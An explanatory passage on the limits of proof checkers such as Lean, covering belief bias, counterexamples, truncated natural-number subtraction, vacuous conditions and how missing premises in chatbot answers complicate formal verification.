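
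### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker such as Lean avoids belief bias because it tests by fixed rules whether each step of a proof follows. Someone must first write the premises, the conclusion and every step in a formal language.

The proof checker Lean would accept a proof that whales are fish from the premises that whales live in the sea and that every animal living there is a fish. Nobody could write a proof that Lean would accept for the argument that whales are mammals because they breathe air. But a failed attempt doesn't show that an argument is invalid, since a better proof might exist. To show that it's invalid, someone has to produce a counterexample, such as crocodiles, which breathe air but aren't mammals. A program can search for counterexamples to simple forms of argument, but there is no general method for advanced mathematics.

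When a proof passes the checker, experts no longer have to look for gaps in it, some of which they might all miss, provided that the checker has no bugs and the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Lean lets users declare new axioms and leave placeholders for unfinished steps, but it can also list any that a finished proof depends on.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose a user asks a model to prove that two natural numbers a and b are equal, and it proves that a − b = 0. That would be enough under ordinary subtraction, but in Lean this valid proof shows only that a is no larger than b, which isn't what the user asked for.

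A statement can also contain conditions that nothing satisfies. For example, any statement about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because there are no such numbers. In a long statement with many technical conditions, a contradiction like this can be hard to see.

Belief can influence this check too. A mathematician who expects a theorem to be true, and who knows that Lean has accepted a proof, may read "a − b = 0" as equality without thinking. But the reader has to check only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the whole proof. Some ways of testing a statement also don't depend on whether it looks right. A reader can try small numbers, since setting a to 2 and b to 3 exposes the subtraction problem. They can ask for an example that meets all the conditions, to make sure one exists. Or someone who hasn't seen the original claim can translate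 the formal version back into ordinary language, and the team can compare the translation with the original.

Ordinary AI answers are harder to formalise because they leave premises out. If a chatbot writes that whales breathe air and so must be mammals, the person or model translating this has to decide whether to add the missing premise. The argument is invalid as written, and adding the premise that every animal that breathes air is a mammal makes it valid but unsound. A translator who already believes that whales are mammals may add a premise without noticing, and the checker will then approve an argument that the chatbot never made.

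A team can reduce this risk by having the translator list every added premise and showing the list to raters. The checker then verifies the inference, and raters only have to decide whether the premises are true.
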